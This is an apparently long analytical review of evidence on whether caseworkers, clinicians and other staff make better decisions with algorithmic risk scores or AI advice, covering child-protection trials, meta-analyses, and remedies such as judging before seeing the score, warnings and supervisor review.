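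The effect sizes are weak evidence of this. Workers closed the reports of about 70% of children, and harm in that group fell by 0.06 standard deviations, so better choices moved about 0.04 standard deviations of average harm to the investigated group. Average harm fell by 0.05, so the investigations would have had to prevent all of the harm that moved and a little more. That could happen if workers also picked families with more to gain from a visit. It seems at least as likely that the true effect is smaller than 0.05, since both estimates have wide margins of error.

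Another check by Grimon and Mills adds almost no evidence that better choices caused the improvement. They drew a thousand random groups of children from their data and estimated the score's effect in each. In groups where the score reduced harm by one more unit among children whose reports workers closed, it reduced harm overall by 0.72 more units. But those children make up 70% of the overall average, so arithmetic alone would give a figure of about 0.70.

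### What the discussion notes reveal

The evidence about attention comes from the notes that teams typed during their meetings. Grimon and Mills had a language model sort the notes into 131 topics, then used the topics to predict whether the team had seen a score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, which suggests that seeing a score changed the notes only a little.

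To find out how they changed, the researchers counted two sets of words. The share of notes that mentioned siblings, several children or custody rose 4.1 percentage points from 59%. The share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose 4.3 points from 65%. The interval for the first change runs from about zero to 8 points, and the second change is only slightly more certain.

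These results fit the explanation but only weakly support it, and the researchers themselves call the evidence suggestive. The list of words about time mixes "new" and "now" with "past", "prior" and "history", so the count would rise whether a team talked more about the new report or about old cases, which the score already covers. The tool also displayed a separate score for each child, which may have led note-takers to mention siblings more often without affecting the decision. And a change in what people write down doesn't show that they decided differently because of it.

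They also found that almost all of the benefit was in difficult cases. The score reduced harm when the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", but had no visible effect on other children. Similarly, it reduced harm when the discussion lasted 15 minutes or longer, but had no visible effect when it was shorter. The effect was largest, at about 0.31 standard deviations, for the 16% of children who had recently been to hospital for a relevant reason, and these children could account for the entire average effect. We would expect this concentration if the score relieved overloaded workers, but also from almost any real improvement, because children who often go to hospital have the most visits to avoid.

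Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score, whatever the number, helped by reminding workers to consider the family's history. If that was the main benefit, a moderately wrong score might have helped nearly as much as a right one. But if workers used the number itself, a wrong score could have misdirected them. An agency could test this by giving some teams a reminder to check the history but no score.

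### What the score might have achieved alone

Testing for complementarity requires comparing caseworkers who see the score with the score alone, but the trial had no group in which the score alone determined which children were investigated. State law wouldn't have allowed such a group, because it requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead estimate what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

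They start with the children whose teams saw no score and compare the workers' choices with those that would have resulted from following the score. The workers' choices were almost unrelated to the scores, so 1,000 children should divide roughly as follows.

| Who would investigate | Children | Harm if the score alone decided |
|---|---|---|
| Both the workers and the score | 90 | Known from hospital records |
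| Neither | 490 | Known from hospital records |
| Only the workers | 210 | Assumed to stay the same without the investigation |
| Only the score | 210 | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit |

Nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped the last group, so the researchers tried a range of values. They also set a floor on harm, because an investigation can't reduce harm for a child who never goes to hospital. When they assumed an investigation reduces harm by less than one standard deviation, teams with the score did better than the score alone. With a larger benefit, the two were about equal. But all the differences were within the margin of error.

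The assumption about the third group strongly favours the score. It means that 210 investigations did no good, although the paper's own explanation is that well-chosen investigations prevent harm. If an investigation helps both groups of 210 equally, swapping one group for the other helps only to the extent that the score finds children with more harm to prevent. The score alone would probably have done worse than the estimate, which supports the case for complementarity.

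The comparison is still no more certain than the trial's main result. If the assumed benefit is zero, the estimate for the score alone equals the harm in the group without scores. The teams' lead is then the trial's 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely significant, and assuming a larger benefit makes the lead smaller. So even with sensible assumptions, the comparison can't provide strong statistical evidence that workers add something to the score.

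The score was also easy to beat because it ignored the new report. Its developers deliberately left current concerns for the workers to assess. Used alone, the score would leave the Coles' bruised two-year-old without a visit, a mistake almost any worker would avoid. A rule that combined the score with the type of allegation would be harder to beat, as would a newer model that could read the report. Grimon and Mills also test a rule that investigates the children who turned out to suffer the most harm, which no one could know in advance. That rule outperforms the teams if an investigation reduces harm by more than half a standard deviation, so a better model could in principle do so too.

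In a second exercise, the researchers test whether workers should have relied on the score slightly more, for example by investigating every child with a score of 20. Without the tool, this rule would have reached many children who later came to harm. With the tool, children with a score of 20 whose reports workers closed did almost as well as the average child, so the rule would have gained little. This argument does not depend on assumptions about what an investigation achieves for other children. However, it relies on the few children with a single score (the improvement has a p-value of 0.07), and an average can hide one or two children in serious danger.

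The researchers also compare how often each group of children would face an investigation. Unlike the comparison of harm, this one requires almost no assumptions, because the scores are known. The score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the tool did. Grimon and Mills count the smaller gaps between groups under human decisions as a gain in equity. That may be right, but these children also suffered more harm when teams had no score, so investigating them more often would not necessarily have been unfair.

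The trial therefore gives moderate confidence that caseworkers with a score make better decisions than caseworkers alone, and makes it plausible that they also do better than the score alone. The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that decisions improved compared with "either party's decisions" alone.

### Caseworkers who explained the score away

The transcripts that Wildeman and his co-authors analysed seem to show something different. They come from 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool from the same developers. The teams discussed 207 reports and could see the score for some of them, chosen at random.

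Staff took little interest in middling scores because they had to choose between investigating a report and closing it, and a score of 12 favoured neither. The screen also showed what share of children with each score later left home, which could have helped staff interpret the score, but nobody in the transcripts discussed those percentages.

When a low score matched a team's decision to close a report, the team said the score made sense and moved on. Teams looked for faults in the tool only when they disagreed with the score. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the parents' drug problems were in the past and the agency had already looked into them. Another thought a score was too high "probably because of the alcohol", since the model couldn't account for the parents having recently stopped drinking. Some of these explanations were reasonable, because the score was not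 based on the new report. Others were guesses, such as when workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not use them.

Wildeman and his colleagues found only two reports in which a score changed the decision. One was a report of physical abuse. The team had decided to close it, but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. The other was a report of sexual abuse, which the team had closed because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the workers contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Both changes were towards more intervention.

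The researchers also found no association between scores and decisions, and took this as confirmation that the scores had little influence. But scores can change decisions without producing such an association. In the Colorado trial, workers also investigated high and low scorers at similar rates, yet they chose different children when they had the score. The Douglas County estimate is also imprecise, as it is compatible with the odds of an investigation falling by about 60% or rising by about 80% for every ten-point increase in the score.

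The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both found that workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. When a Douglas County worker objected that a score overlooked a new stepparent or a recent divorce, she was discussing the kind of fact that Grimon and Mills think the score helped workers notice. This counts as paying attention to complementary information, rather than explaining away a disagreement, only if it led to better decisions. The transcripts contain no outcomes, and the trial has outcomes but only short notes of what people said.

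When teams see the score probably matters too. In Douglas County, teams looked at it after they had discussed the report and reached an initial decision, so anything it made them think of usually came too late. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, somebody read out the score after the allegation and before the team deliberated. Hearing the score at that point can shape the discussion even if nobody follows it. If the attention explanation is right, the score should help in the trial county and do little in Douglas County.

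The Douglas County tool had its own randomised trial, by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who first circulated the results in 2022. When staff could see scores, they were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. The trial had little statistical power to show whether children were better off. It randomised teams by day, so staff might see no score for a family's first report but see one for its next. Over time this makes the two groups more alike and hides any lasting benefit. Grimon and Mills kept each family in the same group to avoid this problem.

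### Do other agencies get the same result?

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which staff responded to scores in the more obvious way. It covered 4,752 children's cases in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw a score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and went into foster care more often, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. This is further evidence that a score can help staff, but later reports are a less independent measure than hospital visits, partly because a child in foster care is no longer at home to be the subject of another report about the parents. Like the Colorado trial, this one tests augmentation, not complementarity.

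In another large county in the western United States, the score mainly affected decisions about low-risk families. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared morning meetings, where teams could see scores, with afternoon meetings, where a technical limitation kept them from doing so. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, teams with access investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. The effects were small and faded over time.

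The same fading may have occurred in the Colorado trial, where the score reduced harm by similar amounts among the first three quarters of the children to enter but not at all among the last quarter. Grimon and Mills note that they could follow the last children only briefly, and that the agency made scores available for everyone once the trial ended. This may well be the whole explanation, but we can't rule out from the data that the teams had begun to pay less attention to the score.

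## How often do people and models together beat the better of the two?

The Colorado trial had no group in which cases were decided by the score alone, so its comparison with the score rested partly on assumptions. Laboratory experiments can measure how well people do alone, how well the model does alone, and how well people do when they see the model's answer. On average across many experiments, people do better with a model than without one, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Results vary enormously from one experiment to another, and few of the experiments resemble the work of a caseworker, who can read a file and make phone calls.

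### Putting different experiments on one scale

One experiment may count correct diagnoses while another measures errors in predicted house prices. To combine them, researchers convert each result into a standardised effect size, usually Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average result with the model − average result of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much participants' results differ, and a small correction prevents overestimates of the effect in experiments with few participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

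The meaning of *g* depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, caseworkers judge 60 of 100 cases correctly alone and 66 with a score that gets 70 right by itself. If the standard deviation is 10 cases, *g* is 0.6 against the caseworkers alone, so there is augmentation. Against the score alone, which is the better of the two, *g* is −0.4, so there is no complementarity.

*g* does not show how many decisions improve, because it also depends on how much participants' performance varies. A gain of four cases in a hundred gives a *g* of 0.8 if participants perform similarly (a standard deviation of 5) and 0.2 if they differ widely (a standard deviation of 20).

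### The pooled results

Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the experiments with altered COMPAS scores, later led the largest review of the question, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found 106 experiments, in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well people did alone, how well the model did alone, and how well the two did together. Many experiments tested several kinds of advice, so the review covers 370 effects.

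| Comparison | Effects | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With people alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks only | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, people better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Same, model better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, simple predictive models | 107 | −0.59 | −0.85 to −0.33 |
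| Same, tasks with numerical data | 24 | −1.08 | −1.28 to −0.89 |

If results follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with a model did better than about 74% of people without one. The true gain may be smaller, because smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared people and models together with the better of the two alone.

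People with a model also did somewhat better than the model alone (*g* = 0.30, interval −0.03 to 0.62). They can beat both people alone and the model alone on average and still do worse than the better of the two, because which one is better changes from task to task. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on one task and 60% on another, the model is right 60% and 80% of the time, and people with the model are right 77% of the time on both. Together they beat the 70% that each averages alone, but on each task they fall short of the 80% that the better one gets. Someone who doesn't know whether people or the model will be better therefore has reason to combine them. That reason doesn't apply to an agency that has tested its score against its staff, because it already knows which is better.

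In 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, or 44%, people using the model beat both the people alone and the model alone. Some of those wins were luck, but luck will also have turned some true wins into losses. The review's estimates imply that true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of about 1.1, much larger than the average effect of −0.23, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular agency. If the true effects follow a bell curve, around 42% of them are positive, meaning the combination does better.

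The last two rows of the table are the closest to risk scores and show the worst results. People still gained about as much from these models as from others, with a *g* of 0.58 for simple predictive models and 0.84 for numerical data compared with people alone. On numerical data, people and models together did so much worse than the better of the two because the models alone were nearly two standard deviations better than people alone.

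### Why it matters who is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the role of relative ability with two tasks from one set of experiments. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to name birds in photographs or to spot fake hotel reviews. A mock AI, whose answers the researchers had written, was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

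| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the model at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That may be true, but these figures can be explained without it. People gained 14 points on the reviews and only nine on the birds. The nine-point gain counted as complementarity because people were already ahead of the model on the birds, whereas on the reviews they needed to gain more than 18 points to beat it.

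In the pooled results, where people are better alone than the model, their own performance is the baseline, so any improvement counts as complementarity. The model improved on people's performance alone by less where people were better (0.40) than where the model was better (0.74). People also made the final decision in over 95% of these experiments, which matters because someone who ignores the model performs as she would have alone. She matches the baseline if she is better than the model and falls far below it if she is worse.

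The 90% bird result appears to come from a group of about 25 people who were told which kinds of bird the AI often got wrong. People who saw only the AI's answers did not clearly beat those who worked alone, and they were worse at telling two similar woodpeckers apart.

Risk scoring mostly resembles the hotel review task, since formulas usually predict at least as well as staff. The model was also better in two thirds of the pooled comparisons, so the overall average of −0.23 partly reflects which tasks researchers chose. The average would have been close to zero if the model had been better in half of the comparisons and people in the other half.

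Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, counted individual decisions in seven studies where clinicians gave their own answer, saw a model's, and then gave a final one. If the model alone is better than the people alone, and people change their answers only when they disagree with it, then here too the two together can beat the model only if most of the people's overrides are right.

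The last two columns count the cases in which clinicians disagreed with the model and kept their first answer.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians with model | Kept answer, right | Kept answer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
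| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

In the three studies where clinicians alone outperformed the model alone, clinicians using the model did better than either, though only narrowly for the X-rays. In the four studies where the model alone was better, clinicians using it never outperformed the model. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and warn that a strong model can discourage people from correcting it.

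Their own counts, however, suggest that clinicians in the four failures overrode the model too much. Clinicians who started with the right answer gave it up for wrong advice only 9% to 15% of the time, but when they started with the wrong answer and the model was right, they kept their answer 59% to 84% of the time. Committing to an answer first probably contributed, as it may have for the jurors who changed so few of their predictions about reoffending. The inexperienced radiologists who followed most of the wrong suggestions about mammograms had the opposite weakness, and neither group was good enough at telling right advice from wrong.

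This evidence comes from only seven studies, and five of them used simulated models, so the researchers largely determined how good the advice was. The X-ray study had the largest gain but contains only 288 judgements.

### Has better AI changed the result?

The experiments in the 2024 review mostly predate today's language models. In October 2026 the same team released an update carried out by AI agents, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

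The second figure comes from 171 effects in 54 experiments, because few of the 451 experiments measured the AI's performance alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, so the figure isn't evidence that complementarity has become rarer since 2024. The automated extraction could contain mistakes, though a second AI model rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors.

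The update bears on risk scores only indirectly, because it covers generative AI, such as systems that write text or code, and excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids. Neither OxRec nor the Allegheny tool would have qualified. But the update does show that the problem persists even with models that have much broader abilities and can discuss a case and give reasons.

### Do people still catch errors once they have seen the answer?

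A person using a model can become more accurate by copying its right answers, correcting its wrong ones, or both. Two studies from 2026 separated these effects. Both tested whether people could help oversee AI systems. They recruited laypeople online and gave them questions with known answers, on topics ranging from factual claims to signs that an AI was being deceptive.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, on 952 questions. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time. A computer rule then chose between the two answers, using the people's mainly when the model was unsure. The chosen answers were right 69.3% of the time. This gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone is about four questions,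 which could easily be chance.

The possible gain was small because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The rule's results also provide no evidence about overrides, because the people whose answers it used hadn't seen the AI's.

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. On the 122 such questions in the test set, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But people gained mostly by adopting the AI's answers. Their accuracy rose 17 points on questions the AI got right and five points on those it got wrong, and the five-point rise could be due to chance.

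*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, using the most common answer from three raters for each question. Here people and AI were about equally good, and there was more room for improvement. Unaided raters were right when Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and right when Gemini was wrong on 13.2%.

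Help from the AI removed much of that room for improvement. In one method, Gemini divided a question into smaller ones and proposed answers to most of them. This raised raters' overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but lowered their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong by itself from 36.2% to 21.8%. Per 1,000 questions, raters gained about 73 right answers where Gemini was right and lost about 53 where it was wrong. Always picking the better answer would give 77% accuracy when choosing between Gemini and unaided raters, but only 71% when choosing between Gemini and the raters it had helped.

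The other method showed three possible answers from Sonnet in random order. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% in cases where Sonnet was wrong, and overall accuracy fell slightly, to 61.7%.

The raters assisted by Gemini scored about one point higher than Gemini alone, but the difference is too small to count as complementarity because it could be due to chance. The result might still satisfy an agency that only wants more correct decisions. But overall accuracy can rise while people catch fewer of the model's mistakes, which should worry an agency that keeps people in the process to catch them.

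Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design the comparison between assisted and unassisted raters as a randomised experiment, so differences between the raters may explain part of the fall. Still, the fall is consistent with the results of experiments in which researchers planted errors in advice.

### How far the averages apply to risk scores

The usual baseline makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. Suppose that people, the model, and people with the model all have a true accuracy of 70%. Researchers can score the model exactly on the test cases, but a group of 25 people might average 68% or 72% by luck. The baseline is the higher of the people's and the model's scores, so it stays at 70% if the people average 68% but rises to 72% if they average 72%. With a standard deviation of 10 points between people, luck raises the baseline by about 0.8 points on average, which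 makes *g* about 0.08 too low.

This bias matters when people and the model perform about equally well, and it disappears when one is much better. In the 2024 review, people with the model were on average 1.14 standard deviations above the worse of the two and 0.23 below the better, so the two were typically far apart. The bias therefore probably explains a small part of the 0.23 shortfall, and almost none of the 0.54 shortfall where the model was better.

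*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared ways of deciding how much stock to order in three scenarios. People who saw a language model's advice averaged 0.534 on the study's performance measure, against 0.484 for a baseline that took the better of person and language model in each scenario. The difference is far larger than chance would explain, and it is more convincing because the baseline is at least as hard to beat as either the person or the model alone.

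Another doubt is that participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten told participants the correct answers as they went along. The average effect of combining people and models, relative to the better of the two alone, was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference is uncertain, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Green and Chen did compare groups with and without feedback, and found that feedback eliminated the benefit of the risk score. Even if feedback generally helps, a judge finds out what a defendant did only months later, and only if she released him, so the average without feedback may be more relevant to courts.

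The most serious limitation of the 2024 review is that most of its experiments gave participants no chance to use information the model lacked. Such information is the main reason to expect a person to improve on a risk score. Experts did no better than other participants, with an average of −0.23 for both, but experts in experiments usually judge prepared cases from much the same image or text as the model. They can't ask the patient about blood thinners or ring the school to find out who looks after the child. The Colorado trial did let participants use such information, so it is more relevant to child protection than the pooled average, even though its comparison with the score alone is weak.

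## What helps people depart from a score at the right moments?

Most participants in the pooled experiments had no information that the model lacked, so an obvious remedy is to provide some. Agencies can also change when staff see a score, what the screen shows about its reliability, who reviews an override, and which cases a person decides. A remedy should make people override more wrong scores without making them override more right ones. Making people more sceptical in general increases both kinds of override. Suppose that 90% of recommendations are right and a warning persuades staff to override an extra 10% of both the right and the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, staff then correct 10 more wrong ones but also override 90 more right ones.

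### Information the model lacks

The best test of whether extra information helps comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and estimate the probability that various conditions were present. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists also saw predictions from a model that used only the X-ray, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. They then compared the radiologists' estimates with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

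The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. The model's predictions did not improve the estimates on average, even though the model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The 4% figure may slightly overstate the benefit of the history, because the specialists had also read it before giving their verdict. The researchers found no clear sign that the history helped more, or less, when radiologists could see the model's predictions. The history seems to have improved readings in general, and there is no evidence that it helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes.

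The radiologists did not ignore the model. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between their estimates and the model's by 18%. This made their readings better when the model was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was somewhere in the middle. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log odds with the model = *b* × model's evidence + *d* × log odds without the model

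The model's evidence is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of its prediction among patients with the condition, divided by the probability of the same prediction among patients without it. A radiologist who combined the sources perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only the information the model adds to her own. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the model far too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

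Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides it is probably an old scar, and puts the chance of disease at 5%. The model gives 30% because of the same shadow. She has already considered the shadow, so she should hardly change her estimate, but she raises it as if the model's score were based on separate evidence. A probation worker makes the same mistake when she raises a client's score because he lost his home, although the model already includes housing.

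Giving the model too little weight cannot by itself make decisions worse, because the person still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but counting the same evidence twice can. The researchers estimate that double counting led radiologists to adjust in the wrong direction in about 23% of readings, and the model's predictions made those readings worse. The predictions clearly improved another quarter of the readings and made the remaining half slightly worse, so the effects almost cancelled out.

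A simpler remedy is to give staff a list of what a score includes and leaves out. The radiologists in this study had already received similar information. The researchers had told them that the model used only the X-ray, shown them 50 examples of its predictions, and made them pass a comprehension test. They still counted the X-ray twice. Because every participant got this briefing, the study can't show whether it helped a little, but it clearly didn't prevent the double counting.

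A list should at least prevent plain misunderstandings, such as the Douglas County caseworkers' mistake about parents' criminal records. The arguments for a list and for access to the original records both rest on observations rather than trials. The researchers who studied the Allegheny hotline think access to the records protected workers from the faulty scores, but all the workers had it, so there was no comparison group.

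### Deciding before seeing the score

If people record their own judgement before they see the score, the score can't anchor that judgement. If the two then conflict, they might notice and look for the reason. Agencies could introduce this step at almost no cost, and several experiments have tested it.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The statements pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system gave the correct assessment in two cases and the opposite assessment in the third. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other half judged it afterwards.

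In the case with the wrong assessment, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the assessment. This gap measures the harm done by wrong advice, since the people who judged first had not yet received any. An agency needs to know what they decide after seeing the assessment. When they saw it and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% of those who had seen it from the start, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

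Few participants in either group accepted the wrong assessment (25 of 150 in total). Most of those who answered incorrectly chose "medium", including 32 of the 74 who had judged first. Counting only agreement with the AI would miss this effect.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and a more precise scale. Again, people were more accurate before they saw wrong advice than after. But judging first made almost no difference once everyone had seen the advice. In all three cases where the AI was wrong, 31% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 30% of the others.

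Other experiments have had better results from asking people to answer before they see the algorithm's suggestion. In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, as described by Agudo and colleagues, participants looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replaced it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who had already given their own answer did better and followed the suggestion less often than people who saw it immediately, though they still sometimes followed it. Buçinca and colleagues call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it forces people to think before they can accept an answer. Green and Chen tested different ways of presenting a pretrial risk score, and people's predictions were most accurate when they made one before seeing the score and then revised it.

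In the experiment closest to risk assessment, online participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*). Some saw the tool's recommendation with the question, and others predicted first and then revised after seeing it. The researchers concluded that the two procedures gave similar results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) questions that conclusion, because a perfectly rational participant could have done better under one procedure than the other. Participants may therefore have used the advice better under one procedure, even though their results were similar.

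A drawback of judging first is that people tend to keep their initial answer even when the model is right, as clinicians did in the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. This tendency may help explain why scores changed so few decisions in Douglas County, where teams saw them only after making an initial decision.

Even if recording a first judgement doesn't improve the decision, it gives an agency data that is hard to get any other way. With a record of what workers thought before they saw the score, the agency can measure how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one, and how often they did the reverse. The Dutch probation services had no such record for OxRec.

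### Explanations, stated uncertainty and warnings

An explanation should let a person see that a prediction rests on something irrelevant, but it can also make a recommendation look more trustworthy, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations undid only a small part of the harm from a biased model. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, review other studies of explanations and find both benefits and increased reliance on wrong advice. The large review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on average.

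Another idea is to state how certain the model is, so that people rely on their own judgement when it is unsure. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had discouraging results for this idea. The model gave its predictions as percentages, so radiologists could see from a figure near 50% that it was unsure, but the middling predictions were the ones that made their readings worse. The Douglas County caseworkers did better because they mostly disregarded middling scores. An agency whose staff are less selective could hide the score when the model is unsure.

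Warnings are the simplest remedy. Vicente and Matute tested them in three experiments with a made-up disease. Participants looked at pictures of dark and light cells and diagnosed the disease by which colour was in the majority. An imaginary AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same narrow majority of one colour.

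In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing. On the pictures where the AI was wrong, the three groups made mistakes 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. On the other pictures, the groups' error rates were almost the same. Students who were given either figure therefore rejected more of the wrong recommendations and hardly any more of the right ones, which is what a good remedy should achieve. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising an AI's errors is better than emphasising its accuracy. But the difference between 13% and 20% could be due to chance, and even the difference between 13% and 29% was clear only in the second half of the AI's wrong recommendations.

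In the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors on the critical pictures, from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated the test with 243 people and added a group that worked without the AI. The table shows how often each group misclassified the pictures that the AI got wrong, and pictures with an equally narrow majority that the AI got right.

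| Group | AI wrong | Equally narrow majority, AI right | AI's problem pictures, after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 4% | 13% | 6% |
| AI without a warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| AI with a warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |

This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People who worked alone got 96% of the critical pictures right, so participants could usually have corrected the AI by looking at the cells. Over 80% of participants in both AI groups said afterwards that they had noticed errors. On average, they estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed it in about a third of the cases where it was wrong.

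Vicente and Matute emphasise the last column, arguing that the warning stopped people from repeating the AI's mistakes in their own later decisions. They infer this because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment only weakly supports this benefit.

A risk score is much harder to check than the colour of a few dozen cells. If a warning cannot reliably get people to use evidence in front of them, it will probably help less when a probation worker can't see the weights in the formula and can at most respond by trusting every score a little less.

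### Feedback, training and incentives

Feedback might teach people when a score tends to be wrong, but the experiments described earlier conflict on whether it helps. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also consider the immediate feedback in laboratory studies unrealistic. An agency could instead give staff a summary of many cases, such as how often families did well after workers closed a report despite a high score. People tend to generalize from a single surprising outcome, and a summary would avoid this, but the argument for summaries rests on statistics, not a trial.

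Short training courses have a poor record. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online lesson about AI errors, cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a brief course in AI literacy did not reduce excessive reliance on AI. AI training also failed to protect physicians in the trial described earlier. The same lesson cites a study by Beck and colleagues in which people sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. That isn't enough to recommend teaching scepticism, because someone who rejected every AI output would catch all the errors but also reject the correct outputs.

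The radiologists' mistakes suggest that training should teach them to give the model more weight when it has found something new and less when it is repeating what they have already seen. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of the model and the radiologists would have had an AUC of 0.88, against 0.85 for the model alone. Perfect training could therefore bring a modest gain in this task. Agarwal and colleagues recommend research into this kind of training, but their experiment doesn't test it.

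In one experiment, some radiologists were offered a chance of a $120 bonus that depended on their accuracy, but this made no significant difference to the results. This suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem, at least in an experiment where no patient was at risk.

### Review by colleagues and supervisors

Discussing a case with colleagues could bring out facts that one person would miss. Every team in the Colorado trial discussed its cases, so the trial cannot show what discussion contributed. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and a committee or an auditor settle any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement, but their results give a reason for it, because participants were usually right until they had to respond to the wrong advice themselves.

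Many agencies require a supervisor to approve an override. This can help by screening out bad overrides or simply by reducing the total number of overrides. In the earlier example, a worker's overrides correct 40 of 1,000 recommendations and spoil 90. If her supervisor approves three quarters of the good overrides and a third of the bad ones, 30 of each remain, and the overrides do no net harm. If the supervisor can't tell them apart and approves half of each kind, 20 good and 45 bad ones remain. Having fewer overrides reduces the net harm from 50 recommendations to 25, but forbidding them would eliminate it.

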